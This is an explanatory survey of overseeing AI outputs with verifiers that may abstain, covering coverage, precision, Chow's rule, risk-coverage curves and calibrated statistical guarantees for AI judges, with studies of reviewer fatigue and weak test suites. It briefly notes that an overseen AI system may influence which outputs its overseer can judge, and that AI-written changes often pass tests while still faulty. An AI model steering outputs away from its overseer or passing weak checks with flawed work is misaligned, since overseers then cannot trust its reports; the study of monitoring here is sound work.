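# Oversight of AI systems when the overseer may abstain: coverage, precision and the uncertified remainder

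## What it means for an overseer to abstain

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it produces or proposes to do before anyone relies on it. The overseer, which many papers call a "verifier", can be a person, a second model, a program, or a fixed procedure that combines several of these. Most checks end in a yes or a no, but some allow a third answer, "I cannot tell", and an overseer that gives this answer abstains. An overseer that need not guess on the cases it understands least should be right more often about the outputs it approves. It will also approve fewer outputs, and someone still has to decide whether to use the ones it abstained on, check them another way, or throw them out.

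### Who checks AI outputs, and what escapes them

Code review is a well-documented form of human checking, in which a colleague reads a developer's change before it enters a shared codebase. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at one large software company. Of those who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Asked about thoroughness, 47% said their reviews now fell short of what they wanted more often, and 19% said less often. More time would not solve everything, because some faulty changes pass every test and only someone who knows the wider product would spot the fault. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem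 but caused a new one in how users view their mail, which the team discovered after the change had gone in.

Overseers can also stop paying attention to small decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is little evidence of inattention. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests. They may have been careless because they were working in a mock environment and not on their own projects. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),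 which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, also found that people clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired or in a hurry. Such approvals are closer to abstentions than to judgments, but they are recorded as approvals.

Models that judge other models' work do not tire in this way. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. But a model judge often lacks information. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the text they receive does not settle the question. Omissions are hard to see for a related reason. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested judges on 32 proofs that each contained one planted, unstated assumption, and a model that judged each proof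 as a whole caught 20.

A test suite runs a program and compares its behaviour with what the test writer expected, so it can judge only what that person thought to test. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, looked at AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, though the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests failed correct work because they required details that the task never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete work passed.

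Proof checkers are much stricter. Lean, a widely used one, can check every step of a mathematical proof if someone has written the proof in Lean's programming language. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Formal checking is harder to apply outside mathematics. For a legal memo or an engineering plan, someone must first decide which formal statement captures what the client needs. Saldivar and Slivinski point out that a bad choice will produce a flawless proof of the wrong theorem.

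### Certify, reject, abstain

An overseer that may abstain can certify an output (judge it sound), reject it (judge it faulty), or abstain and make no judgment either way. The vocabulary varies. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) uses the verdicts TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN, while the verifier in *Trust but Verify* (2026) searches an answer for weaknesses and returns ACCEPT, CHALLENGE or REJECT.

An overseer abstains when it cannot reliably judge an output. This is easy to confuse with rejection because in many systems both stop the output from going out, but a rejection is a claim about the output, which can be wrong. The natural response to an abstention is to supply more evidence or find a better-placed judge, while a justified rejection calls for fixing the work.

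When an overseer can only accept or reject, its verdicts don't distinguish plans it found faulty from plans it lacked the evidence to judge. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, had models review an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out, with "accept" and "reject" as the only options. When one of these models had to review eight actions at a time, it rejected 29 sound plans. For 14 of them, about half, the reason it gave was missing evidence, not an error in the plan. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have moved past plain approve-or-reject gates. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for instance, can hand control back to a person, who changes the proposed action or adds missing context before it runs.

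Other systems merge the two verdicts on purpose. Theoria, Saldivar and Slivinski's verifier, rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps and has models check the justification for each step. It then either certifies the answer or declines it, and "declined" covers both answers with a step that failed the check and answers the system could not put into checkable form.

### The overseen model's own "I don't know"

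There is a large neighbouring literature on models that withhold their own answers, and its terms overlap with those of oversight almost completely. Its central object is the selective classifier. In the definition that Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, take over from earlier work, this is a pair of functions: a classifier *h*, which assigns a label to an input *x*, and a scoring function *g*, which measures confidence in that label. Given a threshold τ, the system returns

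- *h*(*x*), if *g*(*x*, *h*) ≥ τ;
- ⊥, the symbol for abstention, otherwise.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) has the model check its own answer in a second pass and uses the resulting confidence to decide whether to withhold that answer.

The mathematics carries over to oversight without much change if *x* is an AI system's output, the labels are "sound" and "faulty", and ⊥ is the overseer's abstention. Choosing τ is a separate problem. The practical situation is quite different. When an overseer abstains, there is still a finished answer or code change that may be correct, and real pressure to use it, whereas a user whose model withholds its answer has nothing to use and knows it. Oversight also involves two parties, so the system may have some influence over which of its outputs the overseer can judge. This cannot happen when a model abstains on its own answers.

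### A thousand outputs a day

To help define the remaining terms, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, 100 of them faulty, and an overseer gives each output a verdict as follows.

| Verdict | Outputs | Faulty | Sound | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify | 600 | 12 | 588 | 2.0% |
| Reject | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90.0% |
| Abstain | 350 | 43 | 307 | 12.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

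The 600 certified outputs are the certified subset, and the 350 on which the overseer abstained are the remainder. *Coverage* is the share of all outputs that the overseer certifies, here 60%. *Precision* is the share of certified outputs that are sound, here 588 of 600, or 98%. The other 12 are false certifications. Neither number means much alone. An overseer that certified everything would have full coverage and a precision of 90%, which is the accuracy of the system it was supposed to check. One that certified a single easy output a day could have perfect precision but too little coverage to be useful.

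A real deployer would see only the first column of numbers. To fill in the other columns, they would need an audit, which takes more resources but shows whether a sampled output is sound.

Published coverage figures do not all measure the same thing. Saldivar and Slivinski divide the number of certified answers by the number attempted, which matches the definition above. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tests tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, counts an entry as covered if the tool reaches any decision about it, including a rejection. By that definition, the overseer in the table has 65% coverage. Selective risk, the error rate among the cases an overseer chose to decide, also depends on whether rejections count. It is 2% for certified outputs alone and 2.6% with rejections included (17 errors, five of them wrong rejections, in 650 decisions).

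How abstentions are scored can matter far more than those few points. One tool in the HALLMARK tests decided about 86% of the entries. It caught 82.0% of the false references when Kim and colleagues scored each abstention as a verdict of "valid", and 99.2% with the abstentions left out. The difference is even larger for the overseer in the table. It rejected 45 of the 100 faulty outputs, a detection rate of 45%, but leaving out the 43 faults in the remainder raises the rate to 45 out of 57, or 79%.

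Two further terms from logic describe ideals. A verifier has *soundness* if it certifies nothing faulty, and *completeness* if it certifies everything sound. The overseer in the table has neither, since it certified 12 faulty outputs and left 312 sound ones uncertified. A verifier can trivially achieve soundness by abstaining on everything or completeness by certifying everything, so what matters is how much of one it can achieve while maintaining the other. Formal proof and some proposals in which AI systems debate before a judge prioritize soundness, even though this leaves much undecided.

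Figures like these can be evidence in a *safety case*. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

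### Abstaining sorts faults and does not remove them

The system in the example made 100 faulty outputs, and the overseer's review does not change that number. The overseer rejected 45 of them, which a deployer can remove by discarding the rejected outputs. Of the other 55, the overseer certified 12 and abstained on 43. Abstaining concentrated most of the remaining faults in a smaller group, where the fault rate is about six times that of the certified subset.

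Such sorting occurs in practice. Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 185 expert-level exam questions to which a model had proposed answers, 30 of them wrong. Theoria certified its answers to 105 of the questions, and the model's original answers were wrong on 8 of those (7.6%). It declined the other 80, and the original answers were wrong on 22 of those (27.5%). The separation is real but weaker than in the invented example. If the two error rates had been equal, the verdicts would have carried no information about which original answers were wrong, however high the precision.

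The value of the separation depends on what the deployer does with the remainder. If the deployer in the example discards the 50 rejected outputs and releases both the certified outputs and the entire remainder, users receive 950 outputs, 55 of them faulty. They would have received the same outputs from an overseer that could not abstain and approved whenever it was unsure. The certified subset still has a precision of 98%, but users also receive the 43 faults in the remainder. If the deployer withholds the remainder instead, only the 12 certified faults reach users, but 307 sound outputs go unused, more than a third of all the sound work the system did that day.

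The deployer can also pass the remainder to a second checker. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the output of the whole system then matters, rather than the overseer's own record. A second checker who examined all 350 outputs and never erred would find a fault in about one of every eight, and users would receive 907 outputs with 12 faults among them. A tired checker might catch very few. If the second checker caught faults only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands (a different task, so the figure is only illustrative), they would catch about 6 of the 43, and 49 faulty outputs would still reach users, compared with 55 if there were no second check.

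## Choosing between more coverage and more precision

The overseer in the worked example certified 600 of 1,000 outputs. A stricter one would have certified fewer. Researchers have studied this choice of strictness since the 1950s, first as "classification with a reject option" and later as "selective classification". In that literature, "reject" usually means abstain.

### The risk-coverage curve

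An overseer can work like the selective classifier described earlier, with a confidence score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1 for each output *x* and a threshold τ for certifying it. (Rejections would need a second threshold at the low end of the scale.) The predictor is then trivial: it provisionally labels every output "sound", and the score determines when the overseer acts on that label. For *N* outputs,

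- coverage(τ) = (number of outputs with *s*(*x*) ≥ τ) / *N*
- selective risk(τ) = (number of faulty outputs with *s*(*x*) ≥ τ) / (number of outputs with *s*(*x*) ≥ τ)

Precision is one minus the selective risk. Lowering τ step by step raises coverage, and plotting the selective risk at each step gives the risk-coverage curve. The table shows these steps for ten outputs, three of them faulty. Each row shows what happens if the overseer certifies that output and every output above it.

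| Rank | Score | Output | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | sound | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | faulty | 20% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | sound | 30% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.93 | sound | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | sound | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.86 | sound | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | sound | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.71 | sound | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.55 | faulty | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.30 | faulty | 100% | 30.0% |

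With many outputs and a good score, the curve would climb fairly smoothly from left to right. Here it starts at zero, jumps to 50% because the second-ranked output is faulty, sinks to 12.5% at 80% coverage and then climbs to 30%. An overseer that certifies two to seven outputs therefore has both lower coverage and lower precision than one that certifies eight. Being stricter increases precision only if the faults are mostly at the bottom of the ranking.

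### Chow's rule

The classic answer to where the threshold should go comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that output *x* is faulty, given everything the overseer can observe. Say that certifying a faulty output costs *F*, abstaining costs *A*, and certifying a sound output costs nothing. Certifying *x* then has an expected cost of *p*(*x*) × *F*, while abstaining costs *A* for certain. The overseer should therefore certify when

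*p*(*x*) × *F* < *A*, or equivalently *p*(*x*) < *A*/*F*.

Losses from separate outputs add up, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each output also minimises the expected total. If certifying a faulty output carries a loss of 100 and abstaining a loss of 2, the overseer should certify only when the probability of a fault is below 2%. If the loss from a fault is 1,000, the limit drops to 0.2%. Only the ratio matters, so the losses can be in any common unit. The loss from abstaining has to include everything that follows from it, such as a reviewer's time, the delay, and the value of sound work that nobody uses.

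This limit applies to each certified output, not just to their average. If every output has a fault probability below 2%, the average is also below 2%, but an average below 2% can include outputs above it. The overseer in the thousand-output example certified 600 outputs with 12 faults, an average of exactly 2%. At a cost of 100 per fault and 2 per abstention, those faults cost 1,200, the same as abstaining on all 600, so the certificates saved the deployer nothing. Some of the 600 presumably had a fault probability above 2%, and abstaining on those would have lowered the deployer's costs.

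The rule also assumes that the overseer has the true *p*(*x*), but in practice it has only an estimate. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and separate thresholds for different classes of input can do better. For example, an overseer that is overconfident about legal memos but not about code might need a stricter threshold for memos.

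### When the costs are unknown or contested

Many deployers could not put a number on the harm from a fault or the burden of an abstention. The two may not share a unit, as when a fault harms a patient and an abstention takes up a doctor's afternoon. People may also disagree about how to weigh them because they affect different people. Slow releases hurt a software company, while much of the harm from a bug falls on its customers.

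Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, analyse two ways to avoid stating the costs. A deployer can set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. The second suits a team that can review only 200 abstentions a day. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's: rank the cases by their probability of error and accept those below a threshold, with a random choice among cases exactly at the threshold if necessary. People who disagree about costs can therefore agree on how to rank the outputs and disagree only about the threshold.

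A risk target limits the average chance of a fault, so it can allow some outputs that are much riskier than the target. Suppose 90 outputs each have a 1% chance of being faulty and another 10 each have an 11% chance. The average is 2%, so an overseer with a 2% target can certify all 100, whereas Chow's rule with a 2% limit for each output would exclude the riskier ten. An overseer who certifies those ten is acting as if an abstention were at least 11% as bad as a fault. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on a target chosen because it sounded safe.

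Setting the penalty for abstaining to zero doesn't work on its own, because under Chow's rule the system should then abstain whenever any doubt remains. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses a zero penalty for abstaining in a system that checks scientific claims, with the largest penalty for wrongly supporting a claim and a smaller one for wrongly refuting one. The paper avoids constant abstention by minimising risk subject to a constraint on coverage, which reintroduces a penalty for abstaining.

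### Zero errors on noise-free problems

In some problems, an overseer can rule out errors entirely instead of only keeping the risk low. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked when a classifier that may abstain can be guaranteed never to make an error. They assumed that a fixed rule determines every correct label and belongs to a known class of candidates.

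For example, suppose every code change up to some unknown length is sound, every longer one is faulty, and no change exceeds 100 lines. An audit finds a sound change of 40 lines and a faulty one of 70. The cutoff must then be between 40 and 69 lines, so the overseer can approve changes of up to 40 lines and reject those of 70 or more without any risk of error. Changes of 41 to 69 lines could be sound or faulty, so the overseer abstains on them.

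El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy works this way in general: keep every candidate rule that fits the audited examples, and give a verdict only where all of them agree. The true rule is always among those kept, so the verdict cannot be wrong. They proved that no other strategy with certain zero error can have higher coverage. They also proved that with *K* candidate rules and *m* audited examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

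coverage ≥ 1 − (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

Coverage here counts every verdict, including rejections. With 100 candidate rules and 1,000 examples, coverage is at least 92.8% with 95% probability, assuming the audited examples come from the same source as later outputs. If the mix of outputs changes, coverage may fall, but the verdicts stay correct as long as the rule does not change.

The coverage guarantee can fail when the class of candidates is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case with straight-line boundaries in which the surviving rules agree on only a negligible share of new cases, however many examples the classifier has seen, so coverage is zero. They did find good guarantees for infinite classes on some better-behaved data.

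Noise is a more basic obstacle. If two outputs look identical to the overseer and only one is sound, no rule can judge both correctly. For such problems, El-Yaniv and Wiener set a weaker goal in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. They want the classifier to match, with high probability, the best rule in the class on the cases it accepts. If the best rule is wrong on a tenth of those cases, so is the classifier. Most oversight probably faces this problem or a worse one, because nobody has a list of candidate rules for judging whether a legal memo is sound, let alone a list certain to include the right one.

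### Why real curves fall short

Even a perfect ranking cannot keep precision at 100% once coverage exceeds the share of outputs that are sound. If that share is *a*, an overseer that ranks every sound output above every faulty one has 100% precision up to a coverage of *a*. At any higher coverage *c*, it must also certify faulty outputs, and its precision is *a*/*c*. In the thousand-output example, 90% of outputs are sound, so a perfect ranking would have 100% precision at 60% coverage, two points more than the overseer's 98%.

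In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the ceiling as a first check on whether a target is possible. They asked eight small language models to diagnose patients with ultra-rare diseases, and none put the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of cases. To accept a tenth of the cases with 50% accuracy, a model would need to be right in at least 5% of all cases. No confidence score could reach that target, because the models hadn't produced enough correct diagnoses.

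Rabanser and Papernot study the gap between the ceiling and the curve that a classifier actually achieves. They bound it by the sum of five terms, which for an overseer would be roughly as follows:

- Noise: the available information does not settle whether an output is sound, perhaps because the request was ambiguous.
- Approximation error: the overseer's model is too weak to make full use of the information it has.
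- Ranking error: some outputs that are less likely to be sound score higher than others that are more likely to be.
- Sampling error: a limited number of audited outputs gives an imprecise picture of the curve. Halving this term takes about four times as many audits.
- Everything else, mainly imperfect training and outputs that differ from those used to develop the overseer.

Only the noise cannot be reduced without new information. The terms give an upper limit rather than an exact breakdown, and they interact, since a stronger model often ranks better too. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, mostly with image classifiers, found larger gaps with noisier labels, weaker networks and stronger shifts in the data. The effect of data shifts is worrying for oversight, because an AI system's outputs change whenever its developer updates it or its users find new tasks for it.

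### The order matters, not the numbers

Squaring every score in the table turns 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.86 into 0.74, but the order stays the same. An overseer that certified six outputs with a threshold of 0.86 certifies the same six with a threshold of 0.74. The same holds at every other threshold, so the risk-coverage curve is unchanged. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the curve unchanged too.

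Developers often rescale scores to calibrate them, so that about 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are sound. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common method, made scores much better calibrated but left the gap to the ceiling largely unchanged. Temperature scaling cannot change the order of cases when the only labels are "sound" and "faulty", though it can slightly reorder some cases when there are three or more labels. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, narrowed the gap most.

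Calibration still matters for Chow's rule because the rule treats the score as a probability. If abstaining is a quarter as bad as certifying a faulty output, the overseer should certify outputs with more than a 75% chance of being sound. It would certify seven outputs using the original scores in the table, but only five using the squared scores. Bad calibration doesn't change the curve, but it leads the deployer to operate at the wrong point on it.

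By contrast, a better way of ranking cases can make a seemingly useless score useful. Jiang and colleagues studied Exomiser, a program that clinicians use to find the likely genetic cause of a disease. For ultra-rare diseases, its top score did not reliably identify which answers were correct. When they ranked the same cases by the gap between the top two scores, accuracy was 29.0% in the top-ranked tenth, compared with 13.3% overall. El-Yaniv and Wiener found a similar improvement on one medical dataset in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. With the usual ranking, the error rate stayed at 8% or higher however often the classifier abstained, but with their new ranking it fell to zero.

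A deployer cannot tell from the scores alone which of two rankings is better. Jiang and colleagues proved this with two hypothetical worlds that have identical scores and the same overall accuracy. In one, the top score identifies the correct answers and the gap is useless, and in the other the reverse is true. Telling the two worlds apart requires information from outside the scores, such as an audit.

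### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often compare scoring methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. For a finite set, AURC is the average of the selective risks, which is 22.4% for the table. Franc and colleagues point out that this is the risk a deployer should expect if they pick their coverage uniformly at random. The average can mislead real deployers because they don't pick coverage that way.

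Suppose a second overseer ranks the same ten outputs with the faulty ones in fifth, sixth and seventh place. Its AURC is 19.7%, which is better than the first overseer's, but its ranking is worse when measured by pairs. Of the 21 possible pairs of one faulty and one sound output, the first overseer puts the faulty output higher in 6 and the second in 9. The second overseer still has the better AURC because a fault near the top affects almost every row, including the early rows, where there are few other outputs to dilute it. In a list of ten, a fault in first place adds about 29 times as much to the AURC as a fault in last place.

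*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in real data. On a standard set of small photographs, AURC rated a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking above its rival, because the rival had made a few very confident errors. Many of the confident errors involved images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all cases, including those the classifier declined, and averaging that instead. Their measure, AUGRC, is 12% for the overseer in the table and 15% for the second one, which agrees with the count of pairs. When they re-ranked 13 scoring methods this way, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

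The criticism that AURC gives too much weight to confident faults seems right for comparing methods in general. It matters less for a deployer who plans to certify only a small share of outputs, because confident faults are the ones that deployer has to worry about. Even so, the extra weight comes from dividing by a small number, not from how much harm a fault does.

An older measure, AUROC, is simply the share of those pairs in the right order: 71% for the overseer in the table and 57% for the second. It ignores how many outputs are faulty, so an overseer can have an excellent AUROC and poor precision if the system it checks is bad enough. AUGRC takes both into account. For a large sample in which a share *a* of the outputs is sound,

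AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)²/2.

When two overseers check the same outputs, *a* is the same for both, and the two measures always agree on which is better.

Raw areas depend heavily on the dataset, as *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) notes, so other variants compare AURC with its best possible value. Traub and colleagues object that subtracting the ideal area does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. Results can also depend on how much of the curve the area includes. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier comparison that had not stated its coverage range. For one pairing of model and test, the earlier paper's preferred signal beat all the simple signals it was compared with when the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, but not over the full curve.

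All of these measures average over thresholds that a particular deployer will never use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, also reports the coverage a system reaches at a chosen level of risk. With a risk limit of 15%, the overseer in the table can certify 80% of outputs and the second overseer 40%. Lowering the limit to 10% reduces the first overseer's coverage to 10% and leaves the second's at 40%. Which overseer is better depends on the limit, so a deployer who knows their limit has little use for an area measure. They do need a threshold that will keep risk within the limit on new outputs, and choosing one raises further statistical questions.

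### Precision from certifying almost nothing

An overseer can raise its precision by certifying less, and *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be with a good method. As a language model works through a maths problem, the paper's system estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and stops the model if that chance falls below the value assigned to abstaining. This is Chow's rule applied repeatedly during a single answer. On a set of hard competition problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it always answered. When the system stopped it on nine problems out of ten, 64% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 34% for simpler methods at the same rate of abstention. However, the system also reduced the number of correct answers per 1,000 problems from 160 to 64.

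High precision can also hide which cases the overseer avoids. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a medical grading task in which about 70% of cases belong to the lowest grade. A system that referred every case in the rarer grades to a doctor would look very accurate, though it would never judge the cases that matter most. When an overseer certifies very little, the precision figure also becomes unreliable because it depends on so few outputs. In the table of ten, certifying two outputs instead of one lowers precision from 100% to 50%.

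Low coverage can still be the right choice if faults are serious enough. If the penalty is 100 for a fault and 2 for an abstention, certifying only the top output in the table gives a total penalty of 18, from nine abstentions, and certifying any more gives a total over 100. If the penalty for a fault is only 10, certifying the top eight gives the lowest total, 14.

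## Statistical guarantees for the certified subset

A deployer who wants at least 98% precision has to choose a threshold using a limited number of audited outputs. To guarantee that precision, the deployer has to leave a margin for sampling error, because the audited sample may contain fewer faults than usual by chance. If the deployer instead picks the lowest threshold at which no more than 2% of the audited outputs were faulty, the fault rate on new outputs will be higher than 2% roughly half the time.

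### What a clean audit shows

Suppose the deployer has already chosen a threshold, audits 300 randomly chosen certified outputs, and finds no faults. If a share *R* of all certified outputs were faulty, the probability of this result would be (1 − *R*)³⁰⁰. That is 4.9% for *R* = 1% and lower for any higher *R*, so the deployer can rule out fault rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* audits with no faults, the bound is the *R* that solves (1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*. A similar calculation gives the bound when the audit finds one fault.

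| Audited certificates | Bound with no faults | Bound with one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The overseer in the thousand-output example had a false certification rate of 2%. An audit of 300 certificates from such an overseer would typically find about six faults, and the bound would then be 3.9%, nearly twice the observed rate.

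The 95% confidence level means that if the true fault rate were above the bound, a result this good would occur less than one time in twenty. This no longer holds if a developer adjusts the overseer after every fault and repeats the audit until it finds none, because each new audit is another chance to pass by luck. The guarantee also depends on the audit judging outputs correctly. Even a 1% bound may allow many faults, since an overseer that certifies 600 outputs a day could pass six faulty ones a day without exceeding it.

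### Testing thresholds from strict to lax

Choosing a threshold raises the same problem as repeating the audit, because a deployer who tries fifty thresholds and keeps the best has had fifty chances to get a good result by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) avoids this problem for AI judges, and several later methods build on it. The judges read a question and two answers and predict which answer most people would prefer. An error is a disagreement with the human majority, and coverage counts every pair on which a judge states a preference.

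The method needs a confidence score for each case. Language models overestimated how often people would agree with them, so Jung and colleagues simulated a panel of annotators. They prompted the model up to five times, each time with a few example choices from a different annotator, and averaged the probabilities it gave. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This approach cut GPT-4's calibration error by more than half.

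It also needs a calibration set, a random sample of cases that people have already judged. For a given threshold, let *n* be the number of calibration cases that score at or above it, and *k* the number of those on which the judge was wrong. The upper bound on the judge's error rate is the largest *R* for which

P(at most *k* errors in *n* cases, if the error rate is *R*) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With *k* = 0 and δ = 0.05, the bound reduces to the clean-audit formula. The bound is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

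The deployer then tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the error limit, and uses the threshold before it. The table shows an invented example with 500 calibration cases, an error limit of 10% and δ = 10%.

| Threshold | Cases at or above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% | pass |
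| 0.90 | 180 | 9 | 5.0% | 7.8% | pass |
| 0.85 | 250 | 17 | 6.8% | 9.3% | pass |
| 0.80 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% | stop |

The deployer uses a threshold of 0.85, which gives 50% coverage. Someone who relied on the observed error rates would have set it at 0.80 or lower.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order keeps the probability of choosing an unsafe one to at most δ, however long the list, because the search can choose an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one it reaches. The deployer has to fix the list before looking at the results. The first threshold also cannot be so strict that too few cases meet it, because with these settings even 21 cases without an error are not enough evidence to pass.

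The "escalate" in the title refers to a cascade of judges, in which a cheap model judges each case first and the cases on which it abstains go to a stronger model. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge's threshold only on the cases that the earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, each is allowed a probability of at most δ/3 of exceeding the error limit, so the probability that any of them exceeds it is at most δ. If none of them exceeds the limit, neither does the cascade, because its error rate is a weighted average of theirs.

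### Results with judges of summaries and chats

Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, δ = 10% and 500 calibration cases. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, deciding whenever its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
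| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade met the target about as often as the theory predicts. Assuming the judge's confidence was accurate gave much higher coverage but missed the target in most runs. The third method had nearly the same coverage as the cascade, so the margin for chance seems to have reduced coverage only slightly. The comparison is not exact, though, because the cascade also used two weaker models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, for more than half of its decisions.

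On conversations between users and chatbots, the cascade decided 79.1% of cases at a target of 80% agreement with people, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions. GPT-4 alone, judging every case, agreed with people slightly less than 80% of the time. When Jung and colleagues raised the target to 85%, the cascade's coverage fell to 63.2%. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value met that higher target in only 0.1% of runs.

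These models are now old, but the guarantee also holds for a weak judge, which decides fewer cases. The low precision targets are a bigger limitation, because most oversight would need far more than 90%. At a 99% target, the first of three judges would have to decide at least 339 calibration cases without error before any threshold could pass.

### What has followed

The search from strict to lax works well only if errors become more common as confidence falls. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this pattern weakens when a judge must pick the best of many answers, because its probability is spread over all of them. They compared error rates at pairs of confidence thresholds. For one large model judging summaries, agreement with people was lower at the stricter threshold in 14% of pairs when there were five candidates and in 34%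 when there were twenty. To address this, they have the judge first draw up a shortlist that contains people's favourite with, say, 95% probability, and then either pick from the shortlist or abstain. If the second step is also right 95% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the favourite less often when the judge is more confident.

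The shortlist comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. These methods make no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but they need the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) explain in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that abstention can break exchangeability. If the system sets its cutoff for accepting cases from the calibration cases alone, the accepted calibration cases have influenced the cutoff but the new case has not. Xu and colleagues restore exchangeability by including the new case's confidence score when they set the cutoff, so they have to recompute the cutoff for every new case. They also offer a faster version that reuses one cutoff and has a somewhat different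 guarantee.

Many conformal guarantees are weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate* because they hold only on average over possible calibration sets. A method that delivered 95% precision with half of all calibration sets and 85% with the other half would satisfy a 90% guarantee of this kind. A deployer has only one calibration set, and it may well be one that gives 85%.

Other work aims to reduce abstentions. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. With an error limit of 20%, searching raised the coverage of one small model from 7% to 82% on a set of real search queries. On questions that require combining several facts, the same judge's coverage fell from 74% at a limit of 20% to 4%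 at 10% and almost zero at 5%.

Badshah and colleagues choose the best of a large number of threshold pairs, which makes it more likely that a pair meets the error limit by luck. Their main results do not correct for this, though they also report a stricter version that does. Error rates averaged over 100 splits stayed within the limit in every setting, but that is weak evidence for a guarantee that should hold in 95% of individual splits.

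### Guarantees for continuing use

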